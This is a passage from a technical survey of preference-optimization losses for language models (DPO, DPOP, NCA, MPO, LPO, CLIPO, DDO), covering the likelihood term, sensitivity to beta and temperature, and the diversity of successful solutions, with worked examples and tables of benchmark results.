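In the online runs, removing the term lowered the best-checkpoint score by 0.7 to 3.2 points. In the offline runs on the Olmo model, it lowered that score by 2.7 to 8.5 points. The smaller online drop fits Ren and Sutherland's account, since the model itself has just produced the online failures. However, the online runs also used a different model, a higher beta and only 100 steps, and a best-checkpoint score would hide any later collapse.

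### When the likelihood term conflicts with the contrast

The likelihood term works because it is the success's own negative log-probability rather than a difference between scores. Suppose beta is 0.5 and a success has a log-probability of −42 under the reference model. If its score drops from 0 to −2, its log-probability falls to −46, and the likelihood term adds 4 to the loss. The term also continues to raise the success's probability after the contrastive term has weakened. In Leng and colleagues' version, with beta at 2, the two terms push a success's probability up equally strongly at the start of training. Once the margin between a success and a failure reaches 3, the likelihood term supplies about 91% of that upward push in DPO, and training has largely become imitation of the successes.

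Imitating a success can also make a similar failure more likely. In the earlier example, where the contrast changed the success by −1 and the failure by −4, a likelihood update of the same strength would change them by 4 and 5. The combined effect depends on the weight of the term:

| Weight of the likelihood term | Change in success | Change in failure | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −4 | 3 |
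| 0.5 | 1 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Any weight between 0.25 and 0.8 makes the success more likely and the failure less likely. With a smaller weight, the success still becomes less likely, and a larger weight makes the failure more likely.

For a single pair, the likelihood update follows g(s) and the contrastive update follows g(s) − g(f). The two conflict when g(s)·g(f) exceeds ‖g(s)‖², which is exactly when the contrastive update makes the success less likely. Some conflict is therefore unavoidable wherever the likelihood term is needed. In practice, it is hard to choose one weight for that term across many tasks, because the useful range depends on how similar each success is to each failure.

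Parikh, Scarlatos and colleagues (2025), in *LOOKALIKE*, tried to avoid the conflict by applying the two losses at different times. They trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model on 1,434 multiple-choice questions for pupils aged 10 to 13. The model had to produce the wrong answer that a pupil's error would lead to, and describe the error behind a given wrong answer. The table shows accuracy with fixed pairs taken from the questions. DPOP is a variant of DPO that penalises falls in the probability of the preferred output.

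| Training | Wrong answers | Error descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | 47.7 | 54.0 |
| DPOP | 47.8 | 52.7 |
| DPO plus likelihood term | 49.1 | 52.4 |
| DPO and imitation in alternate epochs | 51.4 | 57.0 |

Adding the likelihood term helped with wrong answers but lowered accuracy on error descriptions by 1.5 points. Alternating between batches improved both. On pairs built from the model's own mistakes, adding the term raised accuracy on error descriptions only from 49.3 to 49.7, while alternating raised it to 57.2.

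Parikh and colleagues attribute the weaker results of the joint loss to conflicting gradients, but they did not measure the conflict. Their joint loss also multiplies the likelihood term, which trains imitation, by beta, which is usually well below 1. Alternate epochs give that term its full weight, so the gain from alternating may come partly from more imitation.

The term can also hurt performance on other tasks. Mao and colleagues, drawing on the *SimPO* paper, report that methods with such a term do poorly on chat and question-answering benchmarks. None of Leng and colleagues' fifteen benchmarks has a judge compare chat answers, so their gains don't contradict this. Scores on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, hint at some harm. At the end of DPO training, the term lowered the Olmo model's score from 34.0 to 29.9 and Gemma's from 24.5 to 20.7. Rejection fine-tuning, which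 only imitates, had also lowered IFBench scores on all three models. On IFEval, a similar test, the term raised DPO's score on both smaller models.

### Penalties that depend on each output's own probability

DPOP, which Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024, penalises a success only when it becomes less likely than under the reference model:

L = −log σ(u(s) − u(f) − λ · max(0, −u(s))).

λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the success's score is zero or higher, the loss is identical to DPO's, so the penalty doesn't keep pulling the model towards imitating the success. However, the penalty doesn't guarantee that the success's score will stay above zero. With λ = 1, a score of −2 for the success and −20 for the failure gives a loss close to zero, because the large drop in the failure's score outweighs the penalty.

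NCA, which Chen and colleagues introduced alongside InfoNCA, replaces the comparison within the group with a separate judgement of each output. The task is to decide whether a single output came from the ideal model or from the reference model. With K outputs in the group and the same target shares t(y) as in InfoNCA, the loss is

L = −(sum over outputs of [t(y) · log σ(u(y)) + (1/K) · log σ(−u(y))]).

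The first part raises an output's score and the second lowers it. They balance when u(y) = log(K · t(y)). In the running example of three successes and five failures, rewards of 1 and 0 and a target temperature of 1 give scores of 0.5 for each success and −0.5 for each failure. InfoNCA's loss would be equally low with scores of −1.5 and −2.5. At the minimum of NCA's loss, the best output's score is never negative, because its target share is at least 1/K.

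The values below show the difference for the original pair of cases. They use DPOP with λ = 1 and the two-output version of NCA, which gives the whole target share to the successful output.

| Loss | Scores 0 and −3 | Scores −2 and −5 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| DPOP | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| NCA | 1.06 | 2.19 |

Each term in NCA's loss depends on only one output's score, so a program can process the outputs one at a time without Leng and colleagues' two-pass method. The drawback is that the loss doesn't compare outputs directly. It pushes a failure's score down harder when that score is higher, regardless of how the successes score.

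Chen and colleagues found that NCA prevented the preferred responses from becoming less likely, and that it outperformed DPO on maths and coding when both were trained on pairs. An earlier version of their paper reports that many InfoNCA models produced repetitive text, apparently at random, while NCA models did not. NCA's results on general instructions were mixed. When trained on four responses per prompt, NCA scored 7.52 on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded by GPT-4, compared with 7.63 for InfoNCA. In human comparisons with a DPO model, NCA won 59.4% and InfoNCA 56.9%. These experiments used ratings or preference pairs, so NCA's performance on groups of responses with right-or-wrong labels is still largely untested.

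Mao and colleagues propose a loss, BNF (Bidirectional Negative Feedback), that does not contrast outputs with each other. It weakens the push on a token as its probability moves away from the reference model's in either direction. For a wrong token that starts at 20%, the push on its logit is 0.8, falling to 0.4 at 10% and 0.08 at 2%. With an ordinary log-probability loss, the push would be 0.8, 0.9 and 0.98 at those probabilities. BNF needs only a label for each output and has no beta to tune. In tests on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, it roughly matched the best methods on two question-answering benchmarks, and the models lost less reasoning ability than with DPO or SimPO. But BNF may leave more of a failure in place, because the push fades as the failure becomes rarer.

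A developer can instead keep the loss and change the data. Razin and colleagues repeated their refusal training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Refusal rates rose more than they did when training on all the pairs with a likelihood term. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked similarly, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. This method discards at least 85% of the data, which wastes most of the work of sampling and labelling the pairs. With a group of outputs, a developer might need to drop only the failures that most resemble a success, though none of these experiments tried it.

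## What does the temperature control, and how sensitive is each loss to it?

Beta determines how far probabilities must move before a loss stops changing them, and in most group losses it also affects how the downward push divides among the failures. The target temperature sets the target gap between good and bad outputs.

### Beta in a single pair

An output's score is beta times its log-ratio, log(p(y)/q(y)). Write d for the success's log-ratio minus the failure's. The margin is then βd, and DPO pushes on each output's log-probability with strength β · σ(−βd). A larger beta makes this push stronger at first, but also makes it fade sooner:

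| d | Beta 0.1 | Beta 0.5 | Beta 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.250 | 2.500 |
| 1 | 0.048 | 0.189 | 0.033 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.038 | below 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.003 | below 0.001 |

The push drops to a tenth of its initial strength when the margin reaches about 2.9. With beta at 5, this happens once the ratio of the success's probability to the failure's has grown to 1.8 times its starting value. With beta at 0.5 the ratio must grow by a factor of about 360, and at 0.1 by a factor of about six trillion. Even that requires only a small change per token in a long output. If both solutions have 400 tokens, a change of less than 4% in each token's probability is enough. This pattern is consistent with beta's origin as the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model, since a stronger penalty permits less change.

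### Beta in a group

In Softmax and MPO, each failure's portion of the downward push is proportional to exp(u), so beta decides how unequal the portions are. Suppose three failures have log-ratios of 0, −1 and −2:

| Beta | Log-ratio 0 | Log-ratio −1 | Log-ratio −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | below 0.001 |

With beta at 0.1, the loss gives the three failures almost equal weight. With beta at 5, it gives two of them almost no weight, and a group loss then works much like DPO against the highest-scoring failure.

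This concentration is useful if the labels are reliable, because the push goes to the error that still scores highest, but it is risky if they are not. Suppose the first of the three failures is really a correct solution whose answer the checker could not parse. It probably resembles the successes, so updates that raise their scores tend to raise its score too, making it a likely candidate for the highest-scoring failure. With beta at 5, it would then receive 99% of the downward push, leaving almost none for the two real errors.

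All-Pairs reduces the harm from a mislabelled solution but doesn't prevent it. If a single success also has a log-ratio of 0 and beta is 5, the mislabelled solution has a gradient coefficient of 0.17 in All-Pairs and 0.50 in Softmax. It still receives 99% of the downward push in All-Pairs, because the other two failures have almost no weight. Margin divides the push equally among the three failures at any beta, so the mislabelled solution receives one third.

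### Why a beta tuned on pairs does not carry over

With one success and M failures, the Softmax loss starts with a push of M/(M + 1), compared with 1/2 in DPO.

The push also lasts longer when there are more failures. If the success leads every failure by a margin m, the push is M/(M + exp(m)), which falls to 0.05 at a margin of 2.9 with one failure, 5.0 with eight and 5.7 with sixteen. Raising beta by about 70% would make the push against eight failures fade at the same log-ratio as in DPO, but it would also further strengthen the initial push and concentrate it on fewer failures. No value of beta corrects both the initial strength of the push and how long it lasts, because extra failures add log M to the required margin, whereas beta multiplies the log-ratios. Averaging over the failures instead of summing would remove the extra log M when the failures all score the same.

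MPO doesn't have this mismatch in a balanced group, but it does when most attempts fail.

Kim and Kim (2025), in *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning*, analysed the same dependence in InfoNCE, an older loss of the same form. InfoNCE trains a network to give similar internal representations to matching items, such as two altered versions of one photograph. It divides the cosine similarity of two representations, which ranges from −1 to 1, by a temperature τ, so 1/τ plays the role of beta. If the matching pair has similarity C and the N − 1 non-matching pairs have similarity −C, the size of the gradient is

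(2/τ) · (N − 1) / [(N − 1) + exp(2C/τ)].

At C = 0, the second factor is (N − 1)/N, which equals the M/(M + 1) in the Softmax loss. At C = 1, the similarities are ideal, so the gradient should be close to zero. With τ = 0.25, it is 0.003 for one non-matching pair but 0.040 for fifteen. A lower temperature would shrink this remaining gradient, but it can also stop learning too early. For example, with τ = 0.1 and one non-matching pair, the gradient is already below 0.001 at C = 0.5.

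Kim and Kim conclude that no single temperature suits every task, and the best values they collected from earlier papers range from 0.07 to 0.5. They replace the division by τ with an inverse hyperbolic tangent, which maps the interval from −1 to 1 onto all real numbers. This is less necessary for preference losses, because differences between log-ratios have no fixed maximum. But the dependence on the number of negatives applies to both kinds of loss.

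### Adding or averaging over tokens

The original DPO loss sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an output, and its beta is commonly set to 0.1. Leng and colleagues used a loss that averages over tokens instead, so their betas of 2 to 15 have to be divided by the output's length before they can be compared with 0.1. For a 400-token output, they are equivalent to 0.005 to 0.0375, all below 0.1. A beta of 2 is equivalent to 0.1 only for a 20-token output.

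If the three failures in the earlier example have 400 tokens each, a beta of 5 gives them weights of 0.338, 0.333 and 0.329 when the loss averages over tokens, compared with 0.993, 0.007 and almost nothing when it sums over them.

Averaging can also change which failure the loss pushes down most strongly. Suppose a 100-token failure has a log-ratio of −10 and a 1,000-token failure has −50. The short failure scores higher when log-probabilities are summed, but the averages are −0.1 and −0.05, so the long failure scores higher when they are averaged. When outputs differ in length, no conversion factor makes the two kinds of beta equivalent.

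### A beta sweep for pairs and groups

Leng and colleagues swept beta for DPO and the four group losses in the same offline experiment, with the likelihood term included. The table shows average benchmark scores for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, using the better of the two checkpoints they tested. The last column gives the best beta on the smaller Gemma model.

| Loss | Beta 2 | Beta 5 | Beta 10 | Beta 15 | Best beta on Gemma |
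|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random pair | 48.5 | 46.5 | 44.3 | 43.3 | 10 |
| Margin | 49.8 | 50.4 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 2 |
| MPO | 51.2 | 51.7 | 46.5 | 44.9 | 15 |
| All-Pairs | 52.0 | 50.7 | 47.6 | 45.6 | 10 |
| Softmax | 50.9 | 48.2 | 45.3 | 43.8 | 5 |

On this model, every group loss beat DPO at every beta, but the size of the lead depended on beta. From the lowest beta to the highest, Softmax's lead over DPO shrank from 2.4 points to 0.5, while Margin's grew from 1.3 to 7.9.

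Softmax was the most sensitive loss, with a range of 7.1 points, followed by MPO with 6.8, All-Pairs with 6.4, DPO with 5.2 and Margin with 1.4. Margin is the only group loss that never concentrates its push on a few failures, but such concentration can't be the main reason for the declines, because DPO has only one failure per task and still lost 5.2 points.

The likelihood term is a better explanation. With a high beta, the contrastive push fades after a small change in probability, and the rest of training is mostly imitation. At a beta of 15, DPO and Softmax ended up close to rejection fine-tuning, which averaged 42.7 on this model. Margin is the exception, even though its push should fade just as early. Early fading may help Margin because it would otherwise keep pushing down failures that are already very unlikely.

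The losses look more sensitive to beta because of one benchmark, BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. When beta rose from 2 to 5, DPO's BBH score fell from 71.5 to 51.5 and Softmax's fell from 72.9 to 41.2. MPO's score dropped similarly between 5 and 10. DPO's score on MMLU-Pro, another reasoning test, barely changed, so the BBH drop may reflect a change in how the model presented its answers. Between betas of 2 and 5, BBH accounts for two thirds of DPO's overall decline and all of the decline for All-Pairs. Without BBH, DPO would still lose about 4 points between betas of 2 and 15.

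None of the five losses had the same best beta on both models. Some of this is probably noise, because beta made less difference on Gemma, about 1 point for DPO and 3 for Softmax. The best settings may also lie outside the range tested, because on Olmo, DPO, All-Pairs and Softmax did best at the lowest beta and Margin did best at the highest. Leng and colleagues used only a beta of 2 in the 32-billion-parameter experiment. That was Margin's worst setting on the 7-billion-parameter model, so the comparison may underrate Margin.

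### Hard labels and soft targets

With a hard label, as in DPO, the success has the whole target share, and a wider margin always lowers the loss.

A soft target gives the success a share t and leaves 1 − t for the failure. For a margin m, the loss becomes

L = −t · log σ(m) − (1 − t) · log σ(−m),

which is lowest when σ(m) = t. Any wider margin raises the loss. With rewards of 1 and 0, this is the two-output case of InfoNCA, and the best margin is 1/α, where α is the target temperature.

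Beta determines how much the probabilities must change to reach this margin. The log-ratios must differ by 1/(αβ), which is 1 when alpha and beta are both 1, and 10 when beta is reduced to 0.1. Halving beta at the same target temperature therefore doubles the required difference.

Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, obtained a finite optimum in another way, for models that generate images. Their score measures how much better the trained model removes noise from an image than the reference model does. For a group of N images, each image's weight w is its target share minus 1/N, and the loss is

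L = −(sum of w · u) + (λ/N) · (sum of u²).

The first part raises the scores of the better images, and the second penalises large positive or negative scores. The optimum is u = N · w/(2λ), which stays finite even when the target temperature approaches zero. In that limit, in a group with three equally good images and five equally bad ones, the good images would score 0.83/λ and the bad ones −0.5/λ.

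The setting λ has the same problem with group size as beta. If one image has the entire target share, its best score is (N − 1)/(2λ), which is 0.5/λ in a pair and 3.5/λ in a group of eight. A λ tuned on pairs would therefore let that image's score rise seven times as far in a group of eight.

### Listwise Policy Optimization

*Listwise Policy Optimization* (LPO; Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses soft targets in online training. The model first makes several attempts at a task, and a checker or another program scores them. LPO then builds a target distribution over these attempts and trains the model towards it.

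To build the target, LPO looks for shares w that give a high average reward without departing too far from the model's current shares P. It measures the departure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they differ. The shares that maximise

(sum of w · R) − τ · KL(w‖P)

are proportional to P · exp(R/τ), where R is the reward and τ the target temperature. LPO measures P relative to the model that generated the attempts, so fresh attempts all start with equal shares. As τ approaches zero, the successes take the whole target and, if the attempts are fresh, divide it equally. As τ grows, the target approaches the current shares and there is nothing to learn.

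LPO's second step, projection, adjusts the model so that its shares approach the target. The forward version minimises KL(w‖P), and each attempt's gradient coefficient is P − w, the same form as in InfoNCA. The reverse version minimises KL(P‖w). Qu and colleagues prove that the reverse version's first update after sampling is identical to GRPO's if τ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If τ is 1, the update matches the first update of Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation. If τ is the average reward, it matches the first update of MaxRL, which divides by the average instead.

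These rules produce very different targets. For groups of eight fresh attempts with rewards of 1 and 0, the failures' combined share is:

| Successes in the group | Before the update | Target, τ = 1 | Target, τ = standard deviation | Target, τ = average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 72% | 25% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 62.5% | 38% | 17% | 10% |
| 7 | 12.5% | 5.0% | 0.7% | 4.4% |

The rules differ most on hard tasks. When only one of eight outputs succeeds, a temperature of 1 puts most of the target weight on the failures, while the average-reward rule puts almost all of it on the success.

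In the forward version, the coefficients lie between −1 and 1, sum to zero across the group, and shrink to zero as the model approaches the target. A fixed target would leave failures with some of the probability, as in InfoNCA, but LPO builds a new target around the updated model in every iteration. If the model could match each target exactly over all possible outputs, its probabilities after n iterations would be proportional to the original ones times exp(nR/τ). With τ at 1, the probability of a correct solution relative to a wrong one would grow by a factor of 2.7 in each iteration, and by a factor of about 22,000 after ten. The target temperature therefore controls how quickly failures disappear rather than how many remain.

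Actual updates fall well short of the target. LPO averages log-probabilities over tokens and stops directly updating a token's probability once it has changed by about 20%. In a group with three successes and five failures, the standard-deviation rule requires a gap of 2.1 between the average log-ratios of successes and failures, but this limit stops direct updates at a gap of about 0.4.

#### Results at three temperatures

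Qu and colleagues compared LPO with GRPO, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL, each time giving LPO the same temperature rule as the other method. They trained two Qwen3 base models on the MATH dataset with eight attempts per problem. The table shows single-attempt accuracy, averaged over six maths tests.

| Model and temperature | Existing method | LPO, forward | LPO, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, τ = 1 | 32.2 | 33.4 | 32.9 |
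| 1.7B, standard deviation | 32.5 | 35.3 | 35.0 |
| 1.7B, average reward | 32.4 | 35.0 | 33.6 |
| 8B, τ = 1 | 49.1 | 49.5 | 47.7 |
| 8B, standard deviation | 47.6 | 50.3 | 48.7 |
| 8B, average reward | 48.6 | 50.5 | 50.6 |

The forward version beat the existing method in all six comparisons, by 0.4 to 2.8 points, and the reverse version did so in five. LPO scored lowest at a temperature of 1 with both versions and on both models, up to 2.9 points below its best result. That setting may be too soft for right-or-wrong labels, especially on hard problems. However, the table has no error bars, and Qu and colleagues found no rule that was always best across their wider set of tasks, which included logic puzzles, programming and geometry. They deliberately did not tune the temperature separately, so these results compare three rules rather than fully testing sensitivity to temperature.

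Other experiments help locate the source of the gains. When training made only one update per batch of attempts, the reverse version's curves were practically indistinguishable from GRPO's on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. The proof predicts this match, so the reverse version's advantage must come from later updates on the same attempts. Qu and colleagues also tested a loss that kept the target but removed the comparison within the group, −(sum of w · log p). This loss trains the model to imitate every attempt in proportion to its target share and never directly lowers a failure's probability. Accuracy fell sharply, so a soft target alone was not enough.

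In Countdown tests with groups of 2 to 32 attempts per problem, LPO's advantage was largest when the groups were small. LPO also worked on a 14-billion-parameter model, where the forward version took 70 steps to match the highest accuracy GRPO reached in 200.

### Temperature when the contrast is between representations

*CLIPO* (Cui, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct temperature sweep, but its loss compares the model's internal representations of its attempts, not the probabilities of the outputs. CLIPO averages the model's last-layer activations over each attempt and passes the result through a small additional layer. An InfoNCE loss then measures whether a correct attempt's representation is closer to that of another correct attempt than to the rest of the group. CLIPO multiplies this loss by 0.2 and subtracts the result, capped at 0.5, from the attempt's reward before ordinary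 GRPO training.

Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH and varied the InfoNCE temperature. Their six maths tests differ from the ones used for LPO and include two sets of altered problems. GRPO without CLIPO averaged 42.25 across the six tests.

| Temperature | Average accuracy | Difference from GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 42.13 | −0.12 |
| 0.1 | 43.28 | +1.03 |
| 0.05 | 43.07 | +0.82 |
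| 0.02 | 43.60 | +1.35 |
| 0.015 | 42.91 | +0.66 |

Lower temperatures generally helped, although the lowest did slightly worse. Cui and colleagues suggest that a low temperature gives more weight to failures whose representations closely resemble those of correct attempts. If two similarities differ by 0.1, the larger gets 1.6 times the weight of the smaller at a temperature of 0.2 and about 150 times at 0.02.

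The cap on the subtraction may also explain why the highest temperature brought no benefit. If all 16 attempts look about equally similar, the InfoNCE loss is close to log 16, or 2.8, and a fifth of that exceeds the cap of 0.5. Every correct attempt then has its reward reduced by the same 0.5. Because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, this reduction doesn't change the weights at all when rewards are right-or-wrong, so they are the same as without CLIPO.

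CLIPO reports this same 1.35-point gain as its main result for GRPO on these tests, but its appendix lists a default temperature of 0.05, which gained only 0.82 points. The main result therefore appears to use whichever of five temperatures scored best on the test benchmarks themselves, so it probably overstates the gain somewhat. The sweep shows that a poor temperature can cancel the benefit of this kind of contrast, but its temperature values don't transfer to beta in DPO or MPO, because cosine similarities and log-ratios have different scales.

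## Does the model keep several ways of succeeding or settle on one?

In the running example, two of the three correct solutions use algebra and one lists the cases. Training could make both methods more likely, or it could favour algebra until the model almost never lists cases. Accuracy on this problem might be the same either way, but coverage would be lower in the second case. Coverage is the number of distinct ways of succeeding that a model shows in a fixed number of attempts. With lower coverage, the model would have no other method to use when algebra fails.

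### Summing inside or outside the logarithm

MPO and Softmax divide the downward push among the failures in the same proportions, but they treat the successes in opposite ways. MPO adds up the successes and then takes one logarithm. Softmax takes a logarithm for each success and then averages:

MPO: L = −log [S / (S + F)],

Softmax: L = −(mean over successes of log [exp(u(s)) / (exp(u(s)) + F)]).

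As before, S and F are the sums of exp(u) over the successes and the failures. Suppose that three successes score 1, 0 and −1 and two failures score 0.5 and −0.5. The upward push on each success is then:

| Loss | Success at 1 | Success at 0 | Success at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPO | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Margin | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Softmax | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| All-Pairs | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

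Two thirds of MPO's push goes to the success that has already gained most relative to the reference model, because the push on each success s is proportional to exp(u(s)). Softmax and All-Pairs push hardest on the success that has gained least. They compare each success with the failures separately, so the push on a success fades once that success scores well above the failures, regardless of how the other successes score.

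All the successes start with a score of zero, so MPO favors none of them at first, but a preference develops during training. In the running example, the two algebra solutions are similar, so an update that raises the score of one probably raises the other's too, and algebra is likely to take an early lead. MPO then increases that lead.

As a simplification, suppose that each score rises in proportion to its own push and that updates to one output don't affect the others. Under MPO, exp(−u) then falls by the same amount for every success. It starts at 0.37, 1 and 2.72 for the three successes in the table. When the first value is almost zero, its score is very high, but the other two values have fallen only to 0.63 and 2.35. The scores of those two successes can therefore never rise above 0.46 and −0.85. Under Softmax or All-Pairs, all three scores would keep rising and the gaps between them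 would narrow. In a real model the outputs share parameters, so the two lower-scoring successes would probably gain something from updates to the highest-scoring one.

If the reference model writes one successful solution four times as often as another, giving both the same score preserves that ratio rather than making them equally likely. Softmax and All-Pairs therefore tend to restore the reference model's balance between successes, including any strong preference it already had.

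The same choice arose earlier in computer vision. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020) describes both versions for networks that learn to group images of the same class, and *Ranking Info Noise Contrastive Estimation* (Hoffmann, Behrmann and colleagues, 2022) explains the trade-off. With the sum inside the logarithm, a network can ignore a mislabelled positive example as long as it does well on the others, but it can also ignore a genuine one that is hard to learn. For a language model, the mislabelled example might be a solution that reaches the right answer by luck. If that solution's score lags behind the others, MPO does little to raise it, while Softmax and All-Pairs push it up harder than they push any sound solution.

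### Evidence from search models

The most direct comparison of these losses comes from retrieval, where a model ranks existing passages by relevance to a query and generates no text. In *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained the same small network with several losses on queries that had more than one relevant passage. A language model had labelled the passages and found an average of 6.5 relevant ones per query in MS MARCO, a collection of about 400,000 real web searches. Each training group had eight passages, up to four of them relevant, and passages from other queries served as extra irrelevant examples.

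Their losses use relevance scores in place of u. The "summed" loss has the same form as MPO. The "random" loss draws one relevant passage in each pass through the data and compares it with all the irrelevant ones, so its average over many draws equals Softmax. The "equal shares" loss is the target-matching loss that Liu and colleagues tested on language models. The fourth, LSEPair, adds up all the pairs inside one logarithm:

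L = log(1 + sum over all pairs of exp(u(f) − u(s))).

LSEPair resembles All-Pairs but concentrates more on the lowest-scoring successes, because its push on a success is proportional to exp(−u(s)). In the worked example, it would push the three successes up by 0.08, 0.22 and 0.60. The equal-shares loss would push the leading success down by 0.10, because that success already has more than a third of the group's total, and would push the other two up by 0.18 and 0.28.

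The table shows results for models trained on MS MARCO. The first measure is higher when a relevant passage appears near the top of the ranking, and the second is the percentage of relevant passages that appear in the first 1,000 results. The third scores the top ten results on 200 queries with much fuller labels, and the last is an average score across 14 datasets from other fields.

| Loss | First relevant result | Recall at 1,000 | Fully labelled queries | Other fields |
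|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed relevant passage | 29.9 | 93.6 | 49.0 | 39.3 |
| Random | 30.4 | 94.1 | 53.1 | 38.3 |
| Equal shares | 28.2 | 95.1 | 51.7 | 37.7 |
| Summed, as in MPO | 29.8 | 93.0 | 49.9 | 37.1 |
| LSEPair | 30.6 | 94.8 | 53.0 | 39.5 |

The summed loss had the lowest recall, even lower than training on one relevant passage per query. On the fully labelled queries, which come closest to measuring coverage, it gained less than one point from the additional passages, while the random loss and LSEPair gained about four. This matches the gradient analysis. The equal-shares loss had the best recall but was worst at putting a relevant passage near the top, probably because it limits how high the strongest passage can score.

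Wang and colleagues then tested the idea more directly by changing which relevant passages LSEPair used. Recall fell from 94.8 to 92.7 when it used only the highest-scoring passage, but was 95.1 when it used only the lowest-scoring one. So most of the benefit came from the passages that the summed loss neglects.

Those passages are also the most likely to be mislabelled. When the group size rose to 16 and up to eight passages counted as relevant, LSEPair scored 29.0 on the first measure, below the 29.9 reached with a single relevant passage. Some of the extra passages were probably only marginally relevant, and LSEPair gave those the most weight.

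These results may not carry over to language models. A search model can rank five relevant passages highly at once, but a language model has to divide its probability among all the outputs it could write.

### Direct Diversity Optimization

The losses discussed so far affect the balance between successful outputs only as a side effect. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sets a target for that balance. Its method, DDO, trains agents, which are models that complete a task through a series of actions, using only feedback on whether the whole run succeeded.

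Separate runs are poor comparisons because they usually diverge early, so their later decisions are made in different situations. When Ko and colleagues compared separate runs at the point where they first diverged, 79% of the comparisons fell in the first fifth of the run. DDO therefore starts from one successful run and returns to up to five points along it. At each point, a much larger model proposes up to three other actions and plays each through to the end. This gives up to four actions for the same situation, each labelled by its outcome. With this method, 56% of the comparisons come from the second half of the run.

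An action is labeled a success if the larger model, which has 122 billion parameters, can complete the task afterwards, even though the model being trained, which has 1.7 billion, might not be able to.

#### A target for pairs of successes

DDO applies the ordinary DPO loss to pairs of one success and one failure, and it also compares successes with each other. For two successes, the target ratio of their probabilities is the reference model's ratio raised to a power a between 0 and 1. Setting a = 1 keeps the reference model's ratio, while with a = 0 the two successes should become equally likely. Ko and colleagues mostly used a = 0.5, so if the reference model makes one successful action four times as likely as another, the trained model should make it twice as likely.

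Write d for the first success's log-ratio minus the second's. For the pair, DDO uses the soft-target loss from the section on temperature, with a margin of βd and a target share for the first success of

t = σ(β · (a − 1) · log R).

The loss is lowest when d = (a − 1) · log R. In the four-to-one example, with beta at Ko and colleagues' value of 0.1, t is 0.483. At the start of training, the push on this pair is about a thirtieth of the push on a success-failure pair. It grows if one success pulls far ahead of the other, so the term mainly prevents large gaps.

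The ratio R^a depends only on the two outputs in the pair, although Ko and colleagues describe the target as a distribution over all the successes in a group. The whole loss is therefore pairwise, and a developer could add the same term to DPO without computing a joint loss. So a listwise loss is not necessary to protect coverage, and MPO shows that it is not enough either.

#### Measuring coverage in agents

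Ko and colleagues used three benchmarks. In BabyAI, an agent moves around a grid and handles objects. BabaIsAI is a puzzle in which the agent can change the rules of the game. In WebShop, the agent must buy a product that fits a description. The researchers counted successful runs as the same way of succeeding if they differed only trivially, for example by turning left and then right. In WebShop, buying a different product also counted as a different way of succeeding.

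Their first measure of coverage, ESD (effective strategy diversity), is the number of distinct ways of succeeding divided by the number of attempts. The second, H-ESD, also accounts for how evenly the successes are spread across those ways. It replaces the number of ways with 2^H, where H is the entropy of that spread in bits. Suppose an agent succeeds in 16 of 20 attempts, in four distinct ways. ESD is then 4/20, or 0.20. If each way appears four times, H-ESD is also 0.20, but if one way accounts for 13 of the 16 successes, H-ESD drops to 0.10.

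#### Comparison with DPO and other pairwise methods

All the methods started from the same reference model, which had already learned to imitate successful runs, and used the same groups of actions. Besides DPO, Ko and colleagues tested two methods intended to protect variety. DivPO, which Jack Lanchantin and others introduced in 2025, pairs a rare success as the chosen output with a common failure as the rejected one. One version measures rarity by how often an output appears, the other by its probability under the model. Tie-aware DPO extends the Bradley-Terry model to allow ties, so two successes don't have to be ranked. Its two versions use different formulas for the probability of a tie, one named after Rao and Kupper and the other after Davidson. The table shows averages over the three benchmarks.

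| Method | Success rate | H-ESD | ESD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| DPO | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| DivPO, by frequency | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| DivPO, by probability | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Tie-aware DPO, Rao-Kupper | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Tie-aware DPO, Davidson | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| DDO | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

DPO slightly improved the success rate but lowered coverage, and neither DivPO nor tie-aware DPO did much to prevent the drop in coverage. Only DDO ended with higher average coverage than the reference model.

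Both measures divide by all attempts, so they rise when a model succeeds more often, even if its successes are no more varied. Dividing ESD by the success rate gives a rough measure of variety among the successes alone. On BabyAI it is 0.60 for the reference model, 0.57 for DDO and 0.51 for DPO. On BabaIsAI the values are 0.48, 0.47 and 0.40. By this measure, DDO roughly preserved the reference model's variety, while DPO lost some of it.

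The WebShop results are less certain. DDO's success rate was 0.36 and DPO's was 0.26, a difference of five purchases in 50 tasks. The coverage figures come from only three tasks, with 20 attempts each.

Ko and colleagues also tested whether coverage helps an agent recover from a disruption. On BabyAI, they took successful runs, replaced one action with a different valid one and let the same model continue. DDO succeeded in 75.2% of cases, DivPO by frequency in 70.1% and DPO in 69.7%. With at most 120 runs per method, a gap of five or six points could easily be due to chance.

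#### Which part of the method helps?

Changing the exponent on BabyAI shows the effect of the target for successes:

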